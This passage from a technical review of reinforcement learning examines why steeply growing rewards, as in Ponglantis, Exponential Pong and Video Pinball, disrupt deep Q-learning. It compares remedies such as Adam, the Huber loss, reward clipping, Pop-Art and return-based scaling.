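$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes a thousand times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow a thousandfold and the step hardly changes. This also cancels the quadratic growth in the lower layers, provided that all the gradients grow together.

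Adam cannot change the relative sizes of gradients from samples in the same batch, because the training program averages those gradients before Adam processes them. Suppose that, for some weight, 1 late sample contributes a gradient of 1,000 and 31 early samples contribute -1 each. The sum is 969, so the late sample alone determines the direction of the step. Dividing 969 by any positive number does not change that direction.

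Adam can also prolong the imbalance from one batch to the next. With its usual settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each update and $v$ keeps 99.9%. Suppose a weight has been receiving gradients of 1 and then gets a single gradient of 1,000. Adam's next step is only about three times the normal size, while plain gradient descent would take a step a thousand times the normal size. But $\sqrt{v}$ has jumped from 1 to about 32. Once the jump in $m$ has died away, ordinary gradients produce steps about a thirtieth of their usual size, and the steps take thousands of updates to recover fully. The network would then learn slowly from early samples, even in batches that contain no late ones.

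In the available experiments, this kind of optimiser was not enough. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried RMSprop, which also normalises gradients using a running average of their squares, on their binary-number problem and got results very similar to plain gradient descent. Dann and Thangarajah used Adam for all their agents, including the ones that failed.

Adam may have another drawback when values grow. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), Dohare and colleagues suggested that Adam makes large weights hard to change because the step size limits each update. At the learning rate Dann and Thangarajah used, 0.000025, a weight needs roughly 40,000 updates to change by 1.

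The Huber loss instead limits the influence of each sample. It is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, usually 1, which makes it equivalent to the error clipping in the 2015 DQN. In the example with errors of 10 and 0.01, it reduces the ratio between the two gradients at the network's output from 1,000 to 100. If both errors are above the threshold, it removes the imbalance at the output completely, because both gradients have the same magnitude.

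Like error clipping, the Huber loss makes learning slow and sometimes biased. It also leaves the factor $w$ in the lower layers' update unchanged. When the targets and $w$ grow by a factor of $c$ and the errors are above the threshold, the lower layers' updates still grow by a factor of $c$, though not $c^2$. The Huber loss doesn't eliminate interference either, since Fedus and colleagues used it for DQN and the Memento version still gained 17%.

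Gradient clipping usually limits the size of the whole batch's gradient. If that size is 1,000 and the limit is 10, clipping divides the whole gradient by 100, including the early samples' contribution. This prevents a huge step but, like Adam, doesn't change the ratio between the contributions of early and late samples in the batch.

### Action gaps of very different sizes

A related explanation concerns the action gaps, which an agent must get right to act well, rather than the size of the values. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) arrived at it in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* while studying why low discount factors work badly with function approximation.

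The researchers used a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. The agent could move left or right, sometimes slipping in the wrong direction, and moving left was always best. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration played no part. They estimated the values with a linear method that shared weights between neighbouring states, and varied how many states shared each weight. With a separate entry for every state, the agent found the best policy at every discount factor. When states shared weights, performance fell sharply once the discount factor dropped below a threshold, and wider sharing raised that threshold. The approximator could represent the correct values in every case, so limited capacity did not cause the drop.

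Small action gaps, whether absolute or relative to the values, do not seem to explain the problems with low discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as large, and the results hardly changed. They also added 100 to all the values, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again found no significant change.

They concluded that the real problem was how much the gaps differed between states. They measured this with the action-gap deviation:

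$$\kappa = \operatorname{sd}\left[\log_{10} AG(s)\right]$$

where $AG(s)$ is the action gap in state $s$, and the standard deviation runs over all states with a nonzero gap. If three states have gaps of 0.01, 1 and 100, the logarithms are -2, 0 and 2, and $\kappa$ is about 1.6. Multiplying every gap by 100 leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, which fits the failed attempt to improve matters with larger rewards. In a chain without slipping and with a reward only at the left end, the gap shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step away from the reward. Over 40 steps it falls by a third if $\gamma = 0.99$, but to about a trillionth of its size if $\gamma = 0.5$.

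Progressive rewards can create the same pattern for a different reason. In the made-up task where a mistake ends the episode, the gap is about 100 at the start and 10,000 when the late phase begins. An error of 200 is harmless in the late phase but can reverse the ranking of actions at the start. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the squared loss pushes the network towards similar errors in all states, even though states with small gaps require much smaller errors. They say this explanation needs further experiments. Their evidence that uneven gaps cause the failure is that low discount factors worked on the chain with a method that learns logarithms of values, which evens out many of the gaps.

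This version of the argument holds even if late updates do no damage. A network could learn every value to within 200 points, never get worse at anything, and still play the early phase badly.

### Large targets can make later learning harder

Fitting large values may also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng et al., 2024) tested this by training networks to predict a random number for each of 10,000 images, with a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 added to all the targets. The networks then trained on new random targets, with either the same constant or none. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second, even when the second had no constant. The first task had fixed targets and no bootstrapping, so the size of the targets was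 enough to cause the loss. The networks were trained with Adam, so Adam doesn't prevent this problem either.

Lyle and colleagues found that the networks built such a constant into their features, along a single direction that became much stronger than the others, instead of storing it in the bias of the last layer, where it would do no harm. The singular value of this direction, which measures its strength, was around $10^3$ for targets centred on 0 and around $10^8$ for targets centred on 100. They also found that after a few hundred steps of training on targets with a large average, the gradient overlaps $k$ between different images were close to a single shared pattern. An update for one image then moves the predictions for many others in a similar way, which makes interference more likely.

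Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the damage but did not remove it. Lyle and colleagues found the same problem in a simple DQN task where the agent earned 1 point for naming the class of an image. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the values were all around 100, with only a small difference between right and wrong answers. The network lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, but predicting probabilities over value bins seemed to solve the problem at that discount factor.

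How far this applies to progressive rewards is unclear. Lyle and colleagues added the same constant to every target, but progressive rewards make values large only in the late phase. A network that stores the large values in one dominant direction might still keep useful features for the early phase.

Researchers also disagree about how well plasticity loss in general is understood. *AltNet* (2025) states that its precise cause is unknown and lists changes that tend to accompany it, such as inactive neurons and growing weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory with two causal mechanisms, and also proposes a way of weighting samples that keeps the gradients at a suitable size.

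In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise. They treat runaway value estimates as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, citing Lyle and colleagues' result on large targets. In the hardest noisy tasks, unstable TD learning did more harm than a gradual loss of plasticity. If progressive rewards have a similar effect, an agent's value estimates could go wrong soon after it finds the late phase, well before its network loses the ability to learn.

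## Experiments that isolate the effect

An agent could score poorly in *Video Pinball* for reasons other than growing rewards, so Dann and Thangarajah built their two test games from familiar Atari titles.

### Ponglantis and Exponential Pong

Ponglantis begins as *Pong*, a table-tennis game in which each point is worth 1. Once the agent has 10 points, the game switches to *Atlantis*, where the rewards are about 1,000 times larger. One hit in *Atlantis* is therefore worth around a hundred times as much as the ten *Pong* points needed to get there. In *Atlantis*, according to the documentation of Atari environments in *OCAtari* (2023), the player fires from three posts at enemies descending towards a city, and loses when the enemies have destroyed all seven of its installations. The player can also rebuild installations between waves, so a good player could last a long time. Ponglantis ends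 at the first lost life, which keeps the *Atlantis* phase short and soon sends the agent back to *Pong*.

Exponential Pong keeps the screens, controls and opponent of ordinary *Pong* and changes only the rewards, which it multiplies by 2 to the power of the player's score. The first point is worth 1, the eighth is worth 128, and the twenty-first, which wins the game, is worth 1,048,576, slightly more than the other twenty combined.

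Ordinary *Pong* is easy for a deep Q-network (DQN). *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports eight training runs of a standard DQN on the game, with an average final score of 20.4 out of a possible 21. Exponential Pong changes only the sizes of the rewards, so if a similar agent fails at it, the reward sizes must be responsible.

But changing the rewards alone leaves early and late positions looking almost identical. The same position of ball and paddles can be worth far more at seven points than at none, and only the score at the top of the screen shows the difference. The network has to predict very different values for screens that differ by a few pixels, which is hard even if training on late positions doesn't worsen its estimates for early ones. Ponglantis avoids this problem because *Pong* and *Atlantis* look very different. But it changes the screens and the skills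 required along with the rewards, so an agent might struggle with the switch between games even if the rewards stayed the same size.

### How far away the large rewards are

In both games, whether the large rewards start out beyond the agent's effective horizon depends on how well it already plays.

Suppose $\gamma$ is about 0.9967, as in Dann and Thangarajah's experiments, and each rally in *Pong* lasts 100 steps. An agent that wins ten rallies in a row reaches *Atlantis* after 1,000 steps, and a reward of 1,000 at that point is worth about 35 at the start of the game, more than all ten *Pong* points. An agent that loses as many rallies as it wins needs about 2,000 steps, and the same reward is then worth only about 1.2. So the discounted value of *Atlantis* is smaller for the weaker player, which has more to learn about *Pong*.

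In Exponential Pong, each point the agent wins doubles the next reward, while 100 steps of discounting multiply it by about 0.72. The doubling has the larger effect. For an agent that never loses a rally, the later points count for more than the earlier ones even from the start:

$$G_0 = \sum_{k=0}^{20} 2^k \, \gamma^{100(k+1)} \approx 3{,}100$$

At the beginning of the final rally, the return is about 750,000, roughly 245 times as much. A perfect player's values therefore grow steeply, but they are already large at the start, and a mistake in the first rally would visibly lower the return. A beginner's values include almost none of the reward from later points, because it has not yet reached them.

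### Two existing agents

Dann and Thangarajah tested two established ways of learning from unclipped rewards. One agent used Pop-Art, which rescales the training targets to mean 0 and variance 1. The other used target compression, which learns roughly the square root of each value. Both agents had the same discount factor, optimiser and learning rate. They trained each agent with five random seeds, enough to reveal a consistent failure but not to measure a small difference.

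Both agents did poorly on both games. Dann and Thangarajah's method, Spectral DQN, made much more progress, so the games are not simply too hard for deep Q-learning.

### Errors at different scores

Scores alone cannot show why the agents failed, so Dann and Thangarajah also examined the agents' value estimates in Exponential Pong. They compared the percentage TD error, which is the error relative to the size of the value, between positions with different scores. Raw TD errors would be misleading because an error of 5 is trivial for a position worth 10,000 but serious for one worth 2.

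Pop-Art divides every target by the same number, which does not reduce progressivity. The Pop-Art agent's percentage errors spiked once it reached middling scores. This timing fits the hypothesis, because a network that was too small or a badly chosen step size would presumably cause problems from the start.

By contrast, the target-compression agent's errors stayed near 5% in low-score positions, and it never learned accurate values for positions above about 7 points.

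With this discount factor, one step of delay changes a value by only 0.33%, so a 5% error is as large as the difference between winning a point now and winning it 15 steps later. A single paddle movement often matters less than that, because the agent can usually correct it on the next step. The error could therefore hide which movement is best, unless it affects all the movements equally.

The measure compares an estimate with the agent's own training target, not with the return that follows, so a low percentage error does not prove that the values are accurate. If every estimate were half the correct value, the TD error would still be zero on most steps, because most steps in *Pong* bring no reward. A high percentage error is more informative, although some of it can come from chance.

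### Stuck in the middle

Dann and Thangarajah conclude that the target-compression agent gets stuck in the middle of the game. As it learns to win the first few points, it begins to reach positions where the next point is worth 64 or 128. The errors in those positions are larger, so they take up most of the training and prevent the low-score estimates from becoming accurate. Compression only reduces this imbalance. After the square root, the same percentage error is still about eight times as large for a value of 128 as for a value of 2.

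The agent's early play therefore stays unreliable, and it gets past 7 points too rarely to learn what the higher positions are worth. It reaches the middle often enough for the larger rewards to keep disturbing its early estimates, but too seldom to learn to play the middle well and move on. The argument about progressive rewards predicts this stall.

At 7 points, the next point is worth 128, while the last point of the game is worth about a million. The agent hardly ever reached the largest rewards, so they can't have contributed to the stall. A roughly hundredfold spread in rewards was apparently enough to cause it, so the result is more relevant to ordinary games than the size of the final reward suggests.

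Still, this explanation is inferred from a pattern of errors, and the similarity of the screens could produce much the same pattern. If the network doesn't distinguish scores well, it will confuse positions at 3 points with positions at 7, and both sets of estimates will stay wrong even if no update damages either set. Ponglantis is some evidence against this alternative, since its two phases are easy to tell apart and both agents struggled there too. A more direct test would change the background colour of Exponential Pong with the score. If the agent still got stuck, the similarity of the screens could not be the main reason.

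### Smaller late rewards and a reversed order

Dann and Thangarajah also ran variants of Ponglantis, including one that divided the late rewards by 10 and another that divided them by 100. These versions have the same screens, require the same skills and switch from one game to the other in the same way, so any difference in results must come from the size of the late rewards. Even the mildest version is progressive, because a hit in *Atlantis* is still worth about ten *Pong* points.

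Reverse Ponglantis puts *Atlantis* first and *Pong* second. The rewards vary as much as in the original but shrink as the episode goes on, which separates the effect of growth from that of variability. A network that mainly fits the large rewards may still learn *Pong* poorly, but that no longer stops the agent from reaching those rewards.

| Game | Early reward | Late reward | Late reward relative to early |
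|---|---|---|---|
| Ponglantis | 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Ponglantis, late rewards divided by 10 | 1 | about 100 | 100 times |
| Ponglantis, late rewards divided by 100 | 1 | about 10 | 10 times |
| Reverse Ponglantis | about 1,000 | 1 | a thousandth |
| Exponential Pong | 1 (first point) | 1,048,576 (last point) | about a million times |

The reversed game also showed that the scale of the rewards hurts target compression even when the large ones come first. The agent's failure on the original Ponglantis is therefore weaker evidence about progressive rewards, because scale would have caused part of it in any order. This is less of a problem in Exponential Pong, where the same agent got stuck while the rewards were still around 100.

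### The missing comparison with reward clipping

Dann and Thangarajah did not test reward clipping on either game. In Exponential Pong, clipping would turn every reward back into 1 or -1, so the agent would be learning ordinary *Pong*. Given the average score of 20.4 that Lee and colleagues report, a standard DQN would very likely win almost every rally. It would then collect most of the two million points available without any information about how much each rally was worth.

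Clipping would work in this case because winning every rally is the best policy whatever the points are worth. It would not help an agent that has to choose between a large reward and a small one. The experiments are therefore evidence only that two methods of preserving reward sizes fail when those sizes grow steeply, not that deep Q-learning cannot play such games well.

### Later work and newer agents

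One research group produced all of these results by testing agents from 2021 or earlier on two artificial games. No independent group appears to have repeated either test since, with the original agents or newer ones.

Lee and colleagues cite the work but study a different kind of growth. They multiply all rewards by a factor that rises slowly during training, so the same action earns a larger reward in later episodes. With growth of 2% per 100,000 steps, rewards became about seven times as large over a 10-million-step Atari run. Across 30 games, this raised the average score relative to human play from 219.5 to 244.8.

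Another experiment tested a range of growth rates on eight simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. The agent, soft actor-critic, trains a value network and a separate network that chooses the actions. On a combined score scaled between the worst and best results for each task, it got 68.6 without growth, 81.3 with growth of 2%, and 46.6 with growth of 10%. At 10%, the rewards became about 17 times as large by the end of training. Yet that rate gave the best result of any fixed rate on one task, Hopper.

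Growing rewards are therefore not always harmful, but this is only weak evidence about the damage in Ponglantis. The agents' replay memory held the most recent million steps, so even at 10% growth the newest rewards in it were only about 2.6 times as large as the oldest ones for the same behaviour. In Ponglantis, the memory can contain rewards that differ by a factor of a thousand. The growth in these experiments also doesn't place large rewards after a difficult early phase.

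Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary tabular Q-learning on a slippery 8 by 8 grid, with a reward only at the goal. The agent reached the goal in 48% of attempts without reward growth and in 59% with growth of 1,000% per 100,000 steps, which multiplied the reward by more than $10^{20}$ over the whole run. The tabular agent tolerated far more growth than the control agents did, which fits the view that the danger comes from networks with shared weights, although the tasks were also very different. When the researchers added an easily reached goal with a smaller reward, however, high growth rates made the tabular agent more likely to settle for it.

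In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) propose splitting rewards by size, much as Spectral DQN does, and give *Ms. Pac-Man* as an example of a game where this could help. But the agent in their experiments only separates positive rewards from negative ones, and they tested it on 55 standard Atari games, so their results can't confirm or contradict those on Ponglantis.

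Deep agents have also had trouble with *2048*, where the largest rewards double as the game goes on. Saligram, Bhathal and Manihani (2025) compared the best single-episode scores of four agents. A standard DQN reached 3,988 points, PPO 5,756, and QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns, 8,660. Their own agent, H-DQN, which combines several extensions of DQN, reached 18,210 and built a 2048-tile. Guei's table-based program averages more than 600,000. This gap is consistent with shared weights making growing rewards harder to learn from, but the programs differ in many other ways, and Saligram and colleagues attribute the deep agents' difficulty to delayed and sparse rewards.

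Newer agents often include some protection against large rewards. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) describes an agent that learns many tasks at once and rescales each task's rewards using an estimate of the highest return so far. The agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales rewards using a running record of its discounted returns. Both agents also predict probabilities over a fixed set of value bins, which changes how large errors affect training. At any given moment, though, each agent applies a single scale to the whole task, so a hit in *Atlantis* would still count about 1,000 times as much as a point in *Pong*. It is an open question whether the bins make up for that in Ponglantis, but it should be fairly easy to test because Dann and Thangarajah released their code.

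## Clipping rewards and rescaling targets

One way to protect early play is to remove the growth from the rewards the agent trains on. The 2015 DQN did this by clipping rewards to the range from -1 to 1, although the purpose was to let the same settings work on games with very different scores. In most Atari games the rewards are larger than 1, so clipping makes nearly all of them equal in size. In the made-up task with 1,000 rewards of 1 followed by 1,000 rewards of 100, every reward becomes 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is then about 100 at the start of both phases, so an early mistake matters as much as a late one.

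But clipping changes the agent's goal. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the agent maximises how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. In *Video Pinball*, it earns 1 for a bumper hit whatever the multiplier. Suppose the agent misses two hits while raising the multiplier, but every later hit then scores ten times as much in the game. With clipped rewards, it gives up a reward of 2 and gains nothing, so it has no reason to seek the later phase, when hits score more.

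Clipping also doesn't stop returns from growing when rewards become more frequent. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, note that the size of returns depends on both the frequency and the size of rewards. If a pinball agent hits a bumper every 50 steps early in the game and every 5 steps later on, its returns grow from about 2 to about 20 even with clipped rewards.

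Clipping is often a good tradeoff in Atari. Schaul and colleagues compared several ways of handling scale across 57 games, and clipping gave the highest mean score for an agent with a single value function, even though it makes a few games, such as *Bowling*, impossible to solve. They attribute this to the design of the games, in which collecting many rewards of any size usually leads to a high score. There is no reason to expect the same to be true of investing.

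### How Pop-Art works

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art so that agents could learn from unclipped rewards. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network outputs a normalised value $g(s,a)$, and the agent converts it back to the original units with a scale $\sigma$ and a shift $\mu$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma\, g(s,a) + \mu$$

When a new training target $Y_t$ arrives, Pop-Art first updates running estimates of the targets' mean and variance:

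$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2$$

The statistics step size $\beta$ sets how quickly old targets lose their influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single target of 110 raises the mean $\mu$ from 10 to 20 and the scale $\sigma$ from 2 to about 30.

By itself, this would spoil every prediction that the network makes. A state with a normalised output of 0.5 had a value of 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11, but with the new statistics the same output would mean 20 + 30 × 0.5 = 35. Pop-Art therefore changes the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the last layer to compensate:

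$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

The state's normalised output drops to -0.3, and its value is 20 - 30 × 0.3 = 11, as before. The same correction works for all states at once.

The agent takes a gradient step only after these changes, so the step is towards the normalised target (110 - 20)/30 = 3. With the old statistics, the target would have been (110 - 10)/2 = 50, and the step could have been large enough to do damage.

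The value of 3 is also close to the largest that this $\beta$ allows. Let $d$ be the distance from the old mean to the new target. The distance from the new mean is $(1-\beta)d$, while the new variance is $(1-\beta)(\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta d^2)$, so however large $d$ is,

$$\left|\frac{Y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

The limit is 3 when $\beta = 0.1$ and just under 100 when $\beta = 0.0001$, the setting van Hasselt and colleagues chose for Atari. It holds for any targets, including those from rewards the agent has never encountered.

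A limit of 100 still allows normalised targets far larger than any in the agent's earlier training. If an agent's *Pong* targets have a standard deviation of 0.5 and it then gets its first target of 1,000 in *Atlantis*, $\sigma$ jumps to about 10 and the normalised target is about 100. The jump in $\sigma$ also shrinks the normalised differences between *Pong* values to a twentieth of their former size.

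Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, Pop-Art gives the same predictions as an ordinary network whose lower-layer updates are multiplied by $1/\sigma_t^2$. This scaling cancels the quadratic growth in those updates. The last layer's updates keep their full size, so its weights can grow to match the targets. Adam and RMSprop, by contrast, rescale the updates for every weight, including those in the last layer.

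### Tests of Pop-Art

Correcting the last layer matters in the binary-number problem, where every thousandth target is 65,535 and the others are at most 1,023. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared plain gradient descent, Pop-Art, and a version that normalised the targets without correcting the last layer. The third learned faster than plain gradient descent, but its errors on small numbers rose sharply after each large target because the new statistics had changed all its outputs. Pop-Art avoided this and did much better than either alternative.

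The correction also let Pop-Art adapt its statistics far more quickly. Its best $\beta$ was about 0.3, versus 0.0001 without the correction. With $\beta$ that high, even a target of 65,535 is normalised to less than 1.5, and the scale is almost back to normal about 30 examples later. The network can then train on small numbers at a suitable scale for most of the 1,000 examples between large targets.

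Progressive rewards don't have such long breaks. Once an agent regularly reaches the late phase, nearly every batch from its replay memory contains both early and late steps, so the scale doesn't have time to return to a level that suits the early ones.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. With Pop-Art, the typical gradient sizes for 95% of games lay roughly between 1 and 20, a far narrower range than with clipped rewards. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Measured relative to human play, its scores were higher by a median of 0.4 percentage points and a mean of 34 points.

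The medians are similar, but scores in individual games changed a lot. Pop-Art did much better in *Gopher* and *Centipede* and substantially worse in *Star Gunner* and *Video Pinball*. The *Video Pinball* result is what one would expect if growing rewards harm early play, since clipping hides the growth and Pop-Art doesn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because Van Hasselt and colleagues did not investigate the game. They attribute some of the lower scores in other games to short horizons, because an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that pursues large immediate rewards can lose points in the long run.

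### Why one scale leaves the imbalance unchanged

Gradient sizes in the Atari test are comparable between games, but progressive rewards make targets differ in size within one game. Suppose 10% of an agent's targets, those from late in the game, are 1,000 and the rest are 1. The mean is about 101 and the standard deviation about 300, so Pop-Art turns the late targets into 3 and the early ones into about -0.33, which look like reasonable numbers for a network to learn.

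But the agent needs the differences between action values. If the best early action is worth 0.1 more than the second-best, the normalised gap is 0.1/300, or about 0.0003. According to Schaul and colleagues, the outputs of a newly initialised value network typically vary by about 0.01, which is 30 times that gap.

The ratio between early and late errors stays the same too. After division by 300, errors of 0.01 and 10 become about 0.00003 and 0.03, and the late one is still 1,000 times as large. Subtracting the mean makes no difference, because it shifts the target and the prediction equally. In general, for any two states with errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$,

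$$\frac{\delta_1/\sigma}{\delta_2/\sigma} = \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_2}$$

This applies to every method that uses one linear scale for the whole task, however it chooses the scale.

The choice does affect how small the early signals become. Even a few late targets are enough to shrink them:

| Share of targets that are 1,000 | Standard deviation | Early action gap of 0.1 after scaling | Late error relative to early error |
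|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0032 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0010 | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 300 | 0.0003 | 1,000 times |
| 50% | 500 | 0.0002 | 1,000 times |

Without normalisation, the late updates may be large enough to wreck the network. Pop-Art shrinks them to a safe size, but it also shrinks the early updates by the same factor, so the agent learns its early skills slowly.

### Return-based scaling

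Schaul and colleagues proposed a scale that needs no tuning. Their method, return-based scaling, leaves the targets alone and divides every TD error by $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{V}[R] + \mathbb{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the steps the agent has taken, $R$ is the reward, and $G$ is the return. The discount factor varies because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode, when there is no next state. If episodes last $T$ steps and the discount factor is near 1 on the other steps, its variance is about $1/T$.

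The formula approximates the variance of the TD errors early in training, when the value estimates are poor. Its first term accounts for unexpected rewards. The second accounts for the end of the episode, when the target no longer includes the next state's value and the error can be as large as a whole return. Schaul and colleagues derive the formula by treating several parts of the TD error as independent and using returns in place of the values the agent has not yet learned.

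They considered simpler scales but found a flaw in each. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards ignores the discount factor and any constant added to every reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns gives the same scale to a smooth sequence of values and a jumpy one.

In the made-up task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is about 2,450 and the second about 22,000, so $\sigma$ is about 157. The derivation assumes that rewards are spread fairly evenly over the episode, which is untrue here. It uses this assumption to approximate the average reward as $1-\gamma$ times the average return, and that approximation still works, since the average reward is 50.5 and the approximation gives about 53. The formula therefore gives a sensible overall scale, but it divides early and late errors by the same 157, so the late phase dominates as much as before.

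Schaul and colleagues tested the method on R2D2, training one agent per game on 57 Atari games for a billion frames each. With a single value function, scaling made no meaningful difference. They attribute this mostly to Adam, which already evens out differences in scale between games. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the agent played about as well as one acting at random, whatever the learning rate.

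The result was very different for an agent with ten value functions, or heads, that shared one network. Five heads learned from clipped rewards and five from unclipped ones, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Before each episode, a controller picked the head that seemed most likely to score well. Without scaling, the losses of heads with different discount factors typically differed by a factor of about 100, and the ten-head agent did no better than an agent with one head. When each head had its own $\sigma$, scores rose sharply and every head's value estimates became more accurate.

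This is evidence that large errors can keep a shared network from correcting small ones, which is a central step in the argument about progressive rewards. Some of the gain came from letting the agent pursue clipped rewards in games where that works better, but the unscaled ten-head agent had the same option and did not benefit. The remedy worked because the large and small values belonged to different heads, whereas with progressive rewards they belong to the same head.

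Pop-Art with separate statistics for each head did almost as well on some measures but had a much lower median score. Schaul and colleagues note that Pop-Art's scale follows recent targets, so a rare extreme reward can make it jump, which led to repeated collapses in *Asterix*. Return-based scaling uses the agent's entire history, so it is steadier but slower to adjust.

### A separate scale for each task

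Hessel and colleagues had already used separate scales to train one network on many games. They started with IMPALA, an agent that learns a policy and a value estimate from many games in parallel, and gave the value network one output per game, each with its own Pop-Art mean and scale. All the games shared a single policy.

On 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, adding Pop-Art to IMPALA raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7% of human performance. With unclipped rewards, the original agent scored 0.3% and the Pop-Art version scored 107.0%. The extra outputs don't explain the gain, because an agent with them but without the normalisation did slightly worse than the original IMPALA. Pop-Art also raised the mean score on 30 tasks in a 3D environment from 60.6% to 73.5%.

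The scales that the agent learned differed widely between games. The mean target exceeded 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never rose above 15 in *Bowling*. In *Crazy Climber* and *Q\*bert*, the statistics also changed by several orders of magnitude during training as the agent improved.

The same idea might work for Ponglantis if the agent treated *Pong* and *Atlantis* as two tasks with separate statistics. *Pong* values could still include the discounted value of reaching *Atlantis*, because Pop-Art can convert every prediction back to the original units before computing a target. However, the agent would need to be told which phase it is in. Hessel and colleagues knew which game all their experience came from, but the multiplier in *Video Pinball* climbs gradually, so there is no clear boundary between phases.

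### Normalisation in recent agents

Most recent agents for games and control tasks still apply one scale to a whole task. SimbaV2, the agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by whichever of two numbers is larger:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{r_t}{\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma_{G}^2 + \epsilon},\; G_{\text{seen}}/G_{\text{max}}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is the running standard deviation of the returns, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $G_{\text{seen}}$ is the largest return so far and $G_{\text{max}}$ is the largest value that the value network can predict. If $G_{\text{seen}}$ is 10,000 and $G_{\text{max}}$ is 5, the divisor is at least 2,000, so an early reward of 1 becomes 0.0005 or less. $G_{\text{seen}}$ also never falls, so one lucky visit to the late phase would shrink the early rewards for the rest of training, even if the agent never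 got there again.

*Momba* (2026) adapts this scheme to tasks with several objectives. It drops the standard deviation, which brought no benefit, and scales each objective's rewards by the largest return seen for that objective. This keeps objectives with large returns from outweighing those with small ones, but rewards for the same objective can still grow within an episode.

SimbaV2 does not subtract the average reward, because that can change which policy is best in a task with episodes. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, recommend subtracting it in tasks that never end, where doing so removes a large constant from all the values. In their three-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$, values of about 101, 99 and 100 become 1, -1 and 0. They warn against using the method directly on episodes. In the made-up task, for example, the average reward is 50.5, so centring turns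 each early reward of 1 into -49.5. If a mistake ends the episode, an agent whose horizon is too short to include the late phase does best by making one immediately. Pop-Art avoids this problem because it shifts the targets and then adds the mean back.

Other agents use percentiles, which are less sensitive to outliers. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) divides rewards by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a batch, adapting the way DreamerV3 scales returns. With progressive rewards, this gap could change abruptly. If 4% of the targets are 1,000 and the rest are close to 1, both percentiles fall among the small targets and the gap is tiny. If the share of large targets rises to 10%, the 95th percentile becomes 1,000 and the gap is about 999. The early signals would shrink several hundredfold as the agent began to reach the late phase more often.

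Agents that learn a policy directly often normalise the advantage, which is the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of its state. Bista describes the usual method, which is to subtract the batch's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *K-Score* (2026) points out that running averages of this kind work poorly when the distribution of rewards shifts as the policy changes. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

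The quantity used for scaling can affect results considerably. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) compares ways of scaling the value term in a policy's training objective, using one setting across ten environments. Dividing by the average size of the advantage gave a mean score of 49.3, compared with 29.5 when dividing by the average size of the action value and 24.5 with no division. Adding a constant to every value does not change the advantages, so they better reflect how much the choice of action matters. With progressive rewards, though, the late phase would still contribute most of the average.

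A recent test of Pop-Art shows both its strength and a limit. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), an agent called A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, played a simple catching game with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Each setting had 12 runs:

| Reward multiplier | A2C score | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
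| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art fully restored the agent's performance when rewards were too large, but not when they were too small. It is unclear why it failed with small rewards, since Pop-Art should in principle enlarge small targets as readily as it shrinks large ones. Implementations often set a minimum for $\sigma$ (Schaul and colleagues used 0.001), which could limit the enlargement. The test used the same multiplier for every reward throughout, so Pop-Art's success with a multiplier of 1,000 is little evidence of how it would perform on Ponglantis.

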